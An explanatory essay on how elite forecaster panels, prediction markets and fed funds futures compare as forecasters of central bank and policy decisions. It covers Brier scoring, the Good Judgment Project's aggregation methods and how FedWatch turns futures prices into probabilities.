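# Expert Panels and Markets as Forecasters of Policy Decisions, and Which to Fund for Monitoring AI

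## What panels and markets are and how their forecasts are scored

Three kinds of source give probabilities for decisions by governments and central banks. A small panel of people with good forecasting records can estimate the probability. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on the event, and the price gives the probability. For interest rates, prices in the futures market, which banks use to protect themselves against changes in borrowing costs, also imply a forecast. Panels have lately forecast central bank decisions better than markets have. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises a Financial Times analysis that put the company's own panel 30% ahead of the futures in 2024–2025. Economists have generally expected markets to do best, because traders put money behind their opinions and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price.

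### Three sources of a probability

An elite panel is a group of forecasters, usually ten to about 150, whom an organiser has picked for past accuracy. Each member states a probability, and a formula combines the recent answers into one number. Any system that scores people's stated probabilities and combines them this way is a prediction poll, whether or not its members are elite. The best-known elite panel came out of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Forecasters who finished a season in the top 2% became "superforecasters", and a commercial panel later grew out of the project. Money was a small part of the incentive. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) lists gift certificates of $150 to $250 for anyone who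 made at least 25 forecasts in a season, $100 more for people who came back, and free trips to workshops for superforecasters. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard and an invitation to the elite group.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, typically $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The latest price serves as the forecast, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Traders are rewarded through trading profit. Someone who buys at 30 cents makes 70 cents if the event happens and loses 30 if it does not. A trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, even if the price is accurate. Traders are seldom a cross-section of the public. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, 86% of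 traders in the 2024 election contracts were men and half were under 30. Most trading concerns things other than public decisions; an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) puts sports at about 90% of Kalshi's volume. Some markets use play money, including the Good Judgment Project's own markets, which gave every trader $10,000 of it to start with.

Interest-rate futures are contracts on the level of a rate. The most important one for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the 30-day federal funds future, which follows the overnight rate at which American banks lend to one another. Under CME Group's *30-Day Federal Funds Futures*, a chapter of the exchange's rulebook, the price is 100 minus the average rate over a calendar month, so an average of 4.3275% gives a price of 95.6725. Each hundredth of a percentage point is worth $41.67, so a buyer at that price gains $416.70 if the month's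 average is a tenth of a point lower. Marketplace's *Why do investors literally place bets on whether the Fed will raise* (2025) describes who trades: first banks hedging their funding costs and asset managers hedging interest-rate risk, then speculators, market makers and individuals. Because hedgers may accept a slightly poor price in return for protection, the price can contain a risk premium, which pays for bearing risk and is not part of the forecast. The price gives an expected average rate, and CME Group's FedWatch tool uses these prices to calculate the chance of each decision, called the futures-implied probability.

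These arrangements differ in their information design, meaning whom they ask, how they reward those people, and how they combine and publish the answers. Economists also use the term more narrowly for a separate subject, the theory of how much an informed party should disclose to influence someone else's decision.

### Why markets ought to win

The case for markets usually starts with Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on consists of scattered facts about particular times and places, which no central board could collect but prices can convey. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing what caused the shortage.

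Hayek was writing about how an economy is coordinated, and the price of tin is not a prediction that some event will occur. The efficient market hypothesis connects prices to forecasting by holding that they already reflect the available information, since anyone with information the price lacks can make money from it. If a contract trades at 30 cents and a trader has good grounds for thinking the chance is 60%, each contract is worth on average 30 cents more than it costs. The trader buys, which pushes the price up until the gap closes or the trader runs out of money.

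The quality of the traders is also a worry, because political bettors in particular are prone to wishful thinking. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992) ran a small market at the University of Iowa on the 1988 US presidential election, which they describe in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*. The market's 192 traders, who had put in $4,967 between them, were clearly biased. After the third debate, 80.4% of Dukakis supporters but only 22.2% of Bush supporters thought Dukakis had done better, and people tended to buy shares in the candidate they liked. Yet the market's forecast of Bush's margin of victory was off by less than one percentage point.

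Their explanation, the marginal-trader hypothesis, is that the average trader is biased but the price depends on the few who offer to buy and sell near it. To identify those few, Forsythe and colleagues looked for people whose offers were within two cents of the day's last price, or were accepted by someone else, on at least three days in the final three weeks. They found 22, who had invested an average of $56, compared with $21 for the other traders, and had a median return of 9.6%, compared with zero for the others. Forsythe et al. (1999) acknowledged that the cutoff was somewhat arbitrary and that they had "no direct test" of the idea.

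The Kalshi data of Crane and Strumpf come much closer to a test. People who traded only once in the 2024 election markets put 73% of their money on Harris. Those who traded more than 100 times accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to the politics of their home zip codes. PredictIt, a smaller exchange, limits each trader to $850 per contract, and positions there followed party registration more closely in 2016. The hypothesis implies this result if the limit stops profit-seekers from outweighing partisans. The evidence is good but comes from elections, where $338 million changed hands on Kalshi in a month. A question that few people care about might attract no profit-seekers. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) points out that correction needs informed people who are willing to trade. A distortion can persist in the price if few of them bet against it.

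### Why it might matter more who forecasts

Even on the busiest exchanges, the group of informed traders seems small. According to the Jerusalem Post, a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors studied 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, the large cryptocurrency-funded exchange, and found that roughly 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. If so, one could try to identify those traders in advance and ask them for forecasts.

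Hayek wrote that a body of suitably chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though this only shifted the difficulty to choosing them. One way to choose them is to score their forecasts in a tournament. Credentials are a poor substitute for these scores. In the research that Atanasov and colleagues review, past accuracy predicts later accuracy, while education, professional experience and eminence have surprisingly little relation to forecasting accuracy.

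Their own study measures the effects of the people and the method separately. In the tournament's last season, four groups forecast the same 136 questions: 122 elite forecasters in a market, 139 elite forecasters in a poll, 404 ordinary forecasters in a market, and 430 ordinary forecasters in a poll. In the markets, ordinary forecasters scored 0.215 and elite forecasters 0.173 (lower is better). In the polls, ordinary forecasters scored 0.203 and elite forecasters 0.156. On average, elite forecasters had 21% less error than ordinary ones. Polls scored 0.015 better than markets on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

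The marginal-trader view implies that 404 ordinary traders should have included enough good ones to set the price, but an elite group less than a third that size clearly beat them. This is limited evidence against the view, because everyone started with the same amount of play money. A real market is supposed to work partly by letting skilled traders bring more capital than others. Many of the elite forecasters also chose whether to join the market or the poll, so the tie between the two methods is less certain than the gap between elite and ordinary forecasters.

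### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way of marking forecasts that would give no advantage to a forecaster who said something other than what he believed. The rule in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, is to take the probability given to each possible outcome, subtract 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest, square the differences and add them up:

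score = Σ (fⱼ − oⱼ)²

Here fⱼ is the forecast probability of outcome j, and oⱼ is 1 if j occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2. For yes-or-no questions, many writers count only the event and not its complement, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale and 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a score of 0.2 means considerable skill on the first and very little on the second. With three outcomes, such as raise, hold or cut, an even split scores 0.67.

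Suppose one forecaster gives an event 92% and another gives it 100%. On the 0 to 2 scale, if the event happens, the 92% forecast scores 2 × 0.08² = 0.0128 and the 100% forecast scores 0. If it does not happen, they score 2 × 0.92² = 1.69 and 2. Compared with the 92% forecast, the 100% forecast therefore gains 0.0128 each time the event happens and loses 0.3072, or 24 times as much, each time it does not. So 100% is the better forecast only if such events happen more than 96% of the time. Over 25 such events with one surprise, both forecasters total 2.00. With no surprises, the 100% forecaster does better, with a total of 0 against 0.32, but nobody can tell from the score whether that forecaster was knowledgeable or reckless.

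A good score depends on both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events rated at 70% occur. Discrimination means giving high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to events that will not. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but shown no discrimination, and would have scored 0.42, worse than the 0.19 that the actual forecasts scored.

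The arithmetic is calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were in the first place. For the tournament's last season that last term was 0.61 for everyone, and Atanasov and colleagues report the rest as follows. (The Brier scores are higher than the ones above because these give no partial credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers.)

| Group | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
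|---|---|---|---|
| Elite poll | 0.009 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary poll | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Elite market | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary market | 0.011 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Calibration was good in every group, though slightly worse among elite traders than ordinary ones. The elite groups' whole advantage was in discrimination. A market operator who shows that contracts priced at 70 cents pay off 70% of the time has therefore met a fairly undemanding standard.

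### Policy decisions, and how many forecasts there really are

A policy-decision question is about what an official body will decide by a given date. Examples are whether the Bank of England will raise, hold or cut its rate at its next meeting, and whether a legislature will pass an AI bill before its session ends. A limited number of identifiable people make the decision, and they often explain their thinking in public beforehand. There is therefore probably less of the scattered private knowledge that Hayek's argument relies on, and more public information for a careful reader to use.

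Such questions are also few, but because a forecast can change every day, researchers usually score it every day, which can make a small body of evidence look large. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 1,756 daily forecasts and found the superforecasters ahead on 76% of the days. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, the company that sells those forecasts, but a more basic problem is that the 1,756 days cover only 25 central bank meetings, about 70 days for each. One decision settles all 70 forecasts, so a surprise makes every forecast that leaned the wrong way wrong for the same reason. Each day's forecast is also mostly the same as the previous day's, and the Good Judgment tournament carried a forecaster's last answer forward until a new one arrived. The evidence is closer to 25 observations than to 1,756, and perhaps fewer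 than 25, since meetings in the same stretch of rate cuts share the same economic news.

Pooling the days also gives more weight to questions that stay open longer. Karvetski corrected for this by averaging within each meeting first, which widened Polymarket's deficit from 18% to 24%, but the sample is still only 25 meetings.

Another result from the tournament, a comparison of two market designs on 147 questions, shows how much this can matter. With one score per question, Atanasov and colleagues found a gap of 0.034 between the designs, about 2.3 times its standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. With a score for every day, the gap was 0.026 and the standard error 0.002, a ratio of 13. Their daily model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but not for one market staying ahead on the same question for weeks. The daily scores added no new events, so they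 did not justify the extra confidence.

Even when questions are independent, the worse forecaster can score better by chance. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster whose probabilities contain a good deal of random noise would beat a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions.

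## How a small panel produces one forecast

The first problem in building an elite panel is separating skill from luck. After a few dozen questions, some of the top-ranked forecasters got there by chance and will forecast no better next year than anyone else. Most of what researchers know about dealing with this, and about the later steps between choosing a panel and publishing a single probability, comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won.

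IARPA paid five university teams to find the best ways to collect and combine probabilities from a crowd. The questions were typical of those intelligence analysts face, such as the price of Brent crude or the chance of a clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. Each team could use any method, and the team with the lowest Brier score, averaged over questions and days, won. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), by the project's own researchers, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, reports more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions. With thousands of volunteers, the researchers could randomly assign people to work alone or in teams, with or without training, in a poll or in a market, and measure the effect of each change.

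*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports the project's best-known result, that its best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a forecast of 51% counts, as does one made the day before the answer came out. The comparison with a control group is more informative. Mellers and colleagues report that the best method outperformed the group's simple average by as much as 60%.

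### Choosing the people

To find the top 2% at the end of each nine-month season, the organisers ranked the members of each experimental group by Brier score in the polls and by earnings in the markets. A forecaster's poll score was their average error over every day a question was open. If someone joined a question late or skipped it, the organisers filled the gap with the average score of the other active forecasters in the group, so people gained little by waiting until the answer was nearly certain.

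Rankings like these carry over loosely from year to year. Atanasov and colleagues compared the rankings of people below the elite cutoff who took part in two successive seasons. The correlation was 0.38 among poll forecasters and 0.20 among market traders, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place and 0 that the first ranking didn't help predict the second. One large bet can determine how a trader's season turns out, whereas the worst Brier score a poll forecaster can get on any question is 2. Both correlations leave out the people who qualified as elite, so they probably understate how far skill persists.

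All the third-season superforecasters worked in polls, and those who had qualified through a market scored about as well as those who had qualified through a poll. Only 21 had qualified through a market, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, but markets do seem to be a usable way to find panel members.

If the superforecasters' first season had been mostly luck, their scores should have moved back towards the average in the next one. Mellers and colleagues report that this did not happen, across hundreds of questions and year after year. This isn't a perfectly clean test of skill, because superforecasters also got better teammates and free workshops, which may have hidden some decline.

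Pavel Atanasov, who led much of this research, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that about twenty questions per person were enough to begin giving the better forecasters more influence. Selecting the top 2% suited a tournament with 1,000 to 3,000 forecasters and 100 to 150 questions a season, but Atanasov and colleagues think that taking the top 5% would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

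### Teams and updating

In the last season, the 139 superforecasters in the poll worked in ten teams of 12 to 16. Teammates could share news and debate their reasoning online, but each person entered their own probability, and the team didn't have to agree. A team's score on a question was the median of its members' scores, which gave teammates a reason to help one another.

The project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work alone or in teams of roughly 10 to 15. The teams did better in all four years, despite the risk that members would copy one another's mistakes, according to Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. *Research summary prediction polling*, an outsider's digest of the project's papers, puts the gain at about 10%, with a similar gain from a training module that took less than an hour a year. In one version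 of the experiment, people who could see one another's forecasts but not discuss them did better than those working alone and worse than full teams, so discussion seems to have helped beyond seeing the forecasts. Members of the most accurate teams wrote longer explanations and shared the talking more evenly.

Researchers tried to separate the gains from training, teams and elite grouping into less bias, more information and less noise (random scatter in people's numbers). To their surprise, noise reduction accounted for more than half of the improvement from all three, so teams seem to help more by reducing noise than by pooling what each member knows. This may be good news for policy-decision questions, where much of the difficulty lies in weighing public information consistently.

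Members then have to keep their forecasts current. Questions stayed open for a median of 82 days, and a forecaster who reached the right answer three weeks late scored worse for those three weeks. How often people updated was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. The best forecasters updated often and in small steps. The small steps seem to be a sign of skill, and an organiser probably can't get the same benefit by shrinking everyone's updates with a formula. When researchers shrank all updates by 30% after the fact, accuracy fell significantly, while enlarging them by 30% improved it very slightly.

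### Combining the answers

Suppose a central bank will decide on its interest rate in two weeks, and five panel members have each estimated the probability of a cut. One said 72% this morning. Two others said 60% and 48% earlier in the week. The last two said 40% and 30% six weeks ago, before some weak jobs figures, and have not updated their forecasts since. The simple average is 50%.

The analyst first drops the stale forecasts, which leaves an average of 60%, and then weights the rest by past accuracy. In this example, the 72% forecaster has the best record and gets a weight of 1, while the other two have middling records and get 0.5 each. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) raises each weight to the fourth power, so 0.5 becomes 0.0625 and the best forecaster counts sixteen times as much as each of the others. This moves the average to 70%. Finally,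 the analyst extremises the average, moving it further from 50%. With a setting of 1.5, the panel's published forecast is 78%.

Dana and colleagues applied the same four steps to the stated probabilities of 535 people on 113 yes-or-no questions from ACE, and scored the combined forecast after each step.

| Step | Forecast in the invented example | Brier score in Dana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
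| Simple average | 50% | 0.283 |
| Keep only recent forecasts | 60% | 0.249 |
| Weight by past accuracy | 70% | 0.217 |
| Extremise | 78% | 0.210 |

Dropping old forecasts and weighting people by their records each reduced error by more than 0.03, while extremising reduced it by 0.007. Extremising came last, when there was less error left to remove, so these numbers don't quite rank the steps. Still, most of the benefit came from the first two, which need no theory to justify them.

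The settings came from earlier seasons' data. For the last season, Atanasov and colleagues kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams but 73% from elite teams, probably because superforecasters updated more often and there were fewer of them. The most accurate person had about 16 times the weight of the median forecaster in the ordinary teams and 13 times in the elite ones. Smaller adjustments gave more weight to forecasters who updated often, spent more time on the site, or scored high on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. A new panel has no earlier seasons, so it would have to borrow settings or start with something close to a plain average.

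### Why push the average away from 50%

If p is the combined forecast and a is the setting, the extremised forecast is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The formula raises the odds to the power a. A forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If a is 1.5, the odds become 3.56, which is a probability of 78%. If a is 2, the probability becomes 84%. The forecast does not change if a is 1, and a forecast of 50% stays at 50% for any value of a.

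A forecast of 78% can be justified even if nobody on the panel believes it, because an average throws away evidence when people know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which two experts forecast the next flip of a coin that may be biased to any degree, with every degree equally likely. Each starts at 50%, sees one earlier flip come up heads, and moves to two thirds, so their average is also two thirds. That is correct if both saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice in two flips, and the right forecast is three quarters. Extremising the average with a setting of about 1.6 gives that forecast.

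Random error also tends to pull forecasts towards the middle, because someone whose considered view is 90% can err upward by at most 10 points but downward by as much as 90.

How much to extremise therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The settings chosen from past data fit this. Dana and colleagues used 2 for people working separately. Atanasov and colleagues used 1.5 for ordinary teams, whose members had already shared what they knew, and 1.32 for elite teams. But Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2023 that extremising was unnecessary for superforecaster teams, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) says that the average of such a team needs very little of it or none. This may be compatible with the 1.32 setting, because members of a team pooled their information but the organisers discouraged sharing between teams. An average over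 ten teams could therefore be too cautious even if each team's own average was not.

Extremising a forecast from 70% to 78% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 74% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Mellers and colleagues warn against extremising too much where rare, very large events dominate and the historical record looks deceptively calm. A panel that follows a central bank through a long run of predictable meetings could easily learn to extremise too much and then score badly at the first surprise.

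### Team polls against market prices

If traders correct cautious prices and winners gain influence, a market should do by itself much of what the panel's formula does. In the first large test, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov, Mellers, Tetlock and others randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market, a poll answered alone, or a poll answered in teams. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons.

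Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. After the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, the team polls were more accurate than the market. Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10–20%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

These results did not depend on superforecasters, because the organisers took them out of the main experiment at the end of each season, as Atanasov told Penn Today for *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The comparison is also a little unfair to markets, because the winning poll had both teams and a tuned formula, while traders had no teammates and did not trade for real money. It shows that a well-run poll can beat a well-run play-money market, but it is weaker evidence about which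 feature of the poll made the difference.

Dana and colleagues used the same people for both methods, which removed the differences between the groups. Their 535 forecasters traded in one of the project's markets and had to state the probability they believed before placing each order. The researchers could then compare the market's price with a forecast built from the traders' stated beliefs. The traders weren't rewarded for stating their beliefs accurately, but they seem to have taken the question seriously, since only 16% of their orders would have lost money on average if their stated probabilities were right.

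The prices scored 0.227 and the beliefs, with the full formula, scored 0.210 (lower is better). That gap could be chance (p = 0.15), and it is small, equivalent to assigning the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. The average of the price and the belief forecast also scored 0.210, but it beat the price much more consistently, on 85% of questions (p = 0.004). This is stronger evidence against the theory of efficient markets, because if a price already contained everything the traders knew, averaging it with their stated beliefs would make it worse.

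The beliefs were more accurate than prices in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.232 against 0.271 (lower is better), but prices were slightly ahead in the second half, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues checked whether unaccepted offers to trade contained the information missing from prices, and found no sign that they did. Concentrated trading may partly explain the difference, since the ten most active people accounted for 44% of the shares ordered. The formula gives more weight to people with good records, while a market gives more weight to people who trade a lot, at least until they run out of money.

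Every trader could see the current price when stating a belief, so the formula combined opinions that already took the market into account. The experiment is good evidence that asking people for their beliefs adds information to a market price, but it doesn't show whether the same people would have done as well with no market to look at.

### Panel members against the crowd

Polls and markets perform about equally well, so who takes part matters more. The 2024 study by Atanasov and colleagues was the first to vary both the method and the forecasters. Using elite forecasters improved the Brier score by 0.045, three times the gain from using a poll instead of a market, which was statistically uncertain.

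The formula could not make up for weaker forecasters. A plain average of the elite teams' forecasts, with no weighting or extremising, scored 0.166 (lower is better), while the ordinary teams scored 0.203 even with every refinement. The refinements improved the elite teams' score by 6% and the ordinary teams' score by 11%, from 0.228 to 0.203.

The panel did not need to be large either. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the elite forecast using only some of the ten teams. With two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the plain average scored 0.176, only 6% worse than with all ten, and each of the ten pairs they tried beat the full ordinary poll. They suggest that about 20 forecasters could cover 100 questions over nine months if they work hard. The average superforecaster in the study answered over 70% of the questions and made more than five forecasts on each.

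Extremising also explains much of the gap in score between the elite poll and the elite market, because only the poll's forecast was extremised. When Atanasov and colleagues applied the poll's setting of 1.32 to the market's prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the poll's 0.156. That setting was a fair choice because it had also been the best one for market prices in the previous season. Dana and colleagues found no such benefit for the prices in their market, so an organiser can't count on it.

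The organisers assigned ordinary forecasters at random but let superforecasters who were already active choose between the poll and the market, and 85 of 107 chose the poll. Veterans made up about 60% of the elite poll and under a fifth of the elite market, and they had been the most accurate group of superforecasters in the previous season. Elite poll members also worked in teams, while the traders worked alone. These differences favoured the poll, so a fair comparison might well have narrowed its small lead. In the market's favour, the project had switched to an automated market maker, which helps when there are few traders.

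The size of the elite effect is also a little uncertain. Besides having better records, superforecasters worked alongside one another, went to workshops and had a title to live up to. The study measured the combined effect of selection and this treatment, so an organiser who only selected people might get a smaller benefit.

Using play money stopped skilled traders from bringing in more capital, and it also meant that nobody could lose their savings by being careless. There is little evidence on whether this matters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, mentions three studies. The two that covered only sport found no significant difference between real-money and play-money markets. The third found that real money gave better forecasts on events outside sport, a category that includes policy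 decisions. Atanasov said his experiments had not tested markets with powerful real-money incentives and thousands of traders instead of hundreds.

The economist Robin Hanson, who designed the kind of automated market maker that the elite traders used and whose own team competed in ACE, accepts the findings but objects to the advice drawn from them. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that the same reasoning would bar all but the top 2% of speculators from the stock market. He thinks small elite crowds make sense for a manager who trusts the staff doing the selecting. In law, government and science, where people distrust one another's motives, he expects pressure on whoever certifies the elite to favour some groups and protect insiders. Selection by published scores leaves less room for this than selection by reputation, but someone still writes the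 questions and decides how to score them. A reader pointed out under the post that Mellers and Tetlock, two of the study's four authors, founded Good Judgment and so have a financial interest in the result. That is a reason for outsiders to repeat the experiment, though anyone can check the project's data online.

### The intelligence agencies' own market

The most widely repeated claim from ACE is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. It appeared in a Washington Post column in November 2013 and has circulated ever since, including in Penn Today's article. The evidence usually cited is a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager who ran the programme, and his colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with a classified prediction market in which analysts across the US intelligence community traded. Over 139 questions,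 from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23, a difference of 34.7%.

The difference is real, but the winning method pooled thousands of ordinary forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters, so the result doesn't compare superforecasters with analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both senior staff at Good Judgment, have since confirmed this and said that imprecise language on the company's website added to the confusion. The 2013 column could not have been based on the full results, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when it was published. The 2024 paper by Atanasov and colleagues still cites Goldstein's work as showing that elite forecasters in polls were more accurate than analysts.

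The two groups also used different methods. The analysts traded in a market, while the project's forecasters answered a poll whose results went through the full formula. According to technicalities and colleagues, when the project's own forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and the simple average of the project's poll was notably worse than the analysts' market. This suggests that much of the gap came from the formula, and perhaps some from the superforecasters in the pool. It gives little reason to think that the typical outsider was a better forecaster than the typical analyst. AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes Tetlock's related observation that the margin over the analysts' market was about the same as the superforecasters' margin over the project's own market.

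Goldstein and his colleagues also picked the winning method after seeing how well each candidate did. Choosing the best of many this way overstates how well the winner performs, though probably not by much here, since they reported that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

It is also unclear how much the analysts in the market knew about the questions they traded on. Christian Ruhl, a co-author of a University of Pennsylvania white paper on forecasting, pointed out in a comment on the Arb review that analysts could trade on any question. A specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Ruhl also thinks markets work poorly in classified settings, because secrecy keeps the number of traders small. Nobody has published a test of an alternative in which analysts state probabilities and the same formula combines them. Arb's reviewers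 expect this method would close much of the gap.

Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that the analysts' market was significantly more accurate than the agencies' ordinary written reports. The reports did not give probabilities, so five analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. Mandel (2019) objected in *Too soon to tell* that the comparison could not support the conclusion. The five readers' average Brier scores for the same kind of material ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and the readers who were better forecasters themselves derived more accurate forecasts from the reports (the correlation was 0.98, though with only five people). The scores may have measured the readers' forecasting skill more than the reports' accuracy. An agency that wants to know whether an outside panel would improve on its own analysts first has to get probabilities from those analysts, on the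 same questions and the same days.

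## How a market price is read as a probability

An evaluator must convert a futures price into a probability before scoring the market against a panel, whose forecasts are already probabilities. The conversion rests on assumptions that usually hold but sometimes fail badly. When they fail, the resulting error counts against the market, even though the traders didn't cause it.

### From a futures price to the chance of a cut

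Suppose the federal funds rate is 4.33%, and the Fed will meet once before a later month that has no meeting of its own. The futures contract for that month trades at 95.87, which implies an average rate of 4.13%. With no meeting that month, the rate should stay level throughout, so 4.13% is also the expected rate after the Fed's decision. That is 0.20 points below today's rate. If the Fed will either hold the rate or cut it by 0.25 points, the chance of a cut is 0.20/0.25, or 80%.

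CME Group's FedWatch tool does this calculation, with an extra step when a meeting falls in the middle of a month, because that month's average mixes days before the decision with days after it. The worked example is the meeting of 21 September 2022. The Fed had no meeting in October, so the October price of 96.94 gave the rate after the decision, 3.06%. The September contract implied an average of 2.5525% over 21 days at the old rate and 9 at the new one. If the last 9 days were at 3.06%, the first 21 must have been at 2.335%. The expected rise was therefore 0.725 points, or 2.9 steps of a quarter point. FedWatch treats this as two certain steps and a 90% chance of a third, so it gives a 10% chance of a half-point rise and a 90% chance of a three-quarter-point rise.

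For later meetings, the tool multiplies the probabilities of the decisions at each meeting. The same prices gave a 90% chance of a three-quarter-point rise in September and a 19% chance of another in November, so the tool put the chance of both at 0.90 × 0.19, or about 17%. This is correct only if the two decisions are independent, and they probably aren't, because the inflation figures that lead to a large rise in September will often still worry the committee in November.

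The implied probability is also very sensitive to small differences in price. For a quarter-point move, one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) is worth four percentage points of probability. *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) uses this conversion to describe the effect of American politicians publicly pressing the Fed for lower rates. Each such episode in Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 lowered near-term rate expectations by about one basis point, equivalent to a rise of four percentage points in the chance of a cut at the next meeting.

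That sensitivity matters because the contract is tied to the rate banks pay one another, while the Fed sets a target range. FedWatch's calculation is based on the assumption that the two move together. If traders expect the rate banks pay to rise by two basis points within an unchanged range, the tool's probability of a cut falls by eight percentage points, even though traders' views of the decision haven't changed.

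### When there are more than two outcomes

The futures price gives only the expected rate, which many different sets of probabilities could produce. FedWatch gets a single set by assuming that the next meeting has only two possible outcomes, a quarter point apart.

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) shows that reading a futures price as odds on only two outcomes can hide the chance of others. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, fed funds futures read this way gave a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 25% chance of no change. Kalshi's contracts on the same meeting spread the probability over more outcomes and put less on the quarter-point cut. The 75% probably combined a smaller chance of that cut with some chance of a bigger one. For the October meeting, Kalshi's prices gave some probability to seven outcomes.

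The invented figures below all imply an average cut of 18.75 basis points, so a futures price can't tell them apart.

| | No change | Quarter-point cut | Half-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes only | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| A small chance of a larger cut | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| A wide spread | 40% | 45% | 15% |

They would get very different Brier scores. If the Fed makes no change, the first row scores 1.13 on the 0-to-2 scale and the last scores 0.59. If it cuts by a quarter point, the first scores 0.13 and the last 0.49. A comparison between a panel and futures-implied probabilities therefore tests the two-outcome rule as well as the traders' forecasts. The rule usually does little harm, because the Fed tends to signal its decisions and two outcomes cover nearly all the probability by the week of the meeting. It does the most harm when the meeting is far off or the size of the move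 is in real doubt.

On 4 December 2026, for example, FedWatch showed a 92.6% chance of a quarter-point rise at the Fed's meeting of 8–9 December, a 7.4% chance of a larger rise and a 0% chance of no change, according to EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Pricing Puts December Rate-Hike Odds at 92.6%* (2026). The reading coincided with news that US payrolls had fallen by 6,000 in November, so it is hard to believe that nobody thought rates might stay the same.

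The zero probability of no change comes from the arithmetic. The futures implied an expected rise of about 26.9 basis points. Because this is above 25, the rule treats a quarter-point rise as the minimum and assigns the excess to a half-point rise. But a 5% chance of no change, 82.6% of a quarter-point rise and 12.4% of a half-point rise would produce the same price. The excess is also less than two basis points, so it could come from drift in the rate banks pay, or from a risk premium, even if nobody expected a half-point rise. EconoTimes' *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December* (2026) reports a similar figure for the quarter-point rise from a market that needs no such rule.

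### Reading a ladder of contracts

Kalshi avoids the two-outcome problem by listing many contracts on the same meeting, each paying $1 if the rate ends up above a stated level. Diercks and colleagues give an example from 22 July 2025, for the meeting that December. The contract for a rate above 4.00% last traded at 40 cents, and the one for a rate above 4.25% at 22 cents. Buying the first and selling the second costs a net 18 cents and returns $1 only if the rate ends up above 4.00% but no higher than 4.25%. The prices therefore imply an 18% chance of that outcome.

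Kalshi settles these contracts on the top of the Fed's target range, so the 18% is the chance of a range of 4.00–4.25%, one quarter-point cut from the July range. The 22-cent price means a 22% chance of no cut by December. The remaining 60% is the chance of two or more cuts, divided among the contracts for lower rates.

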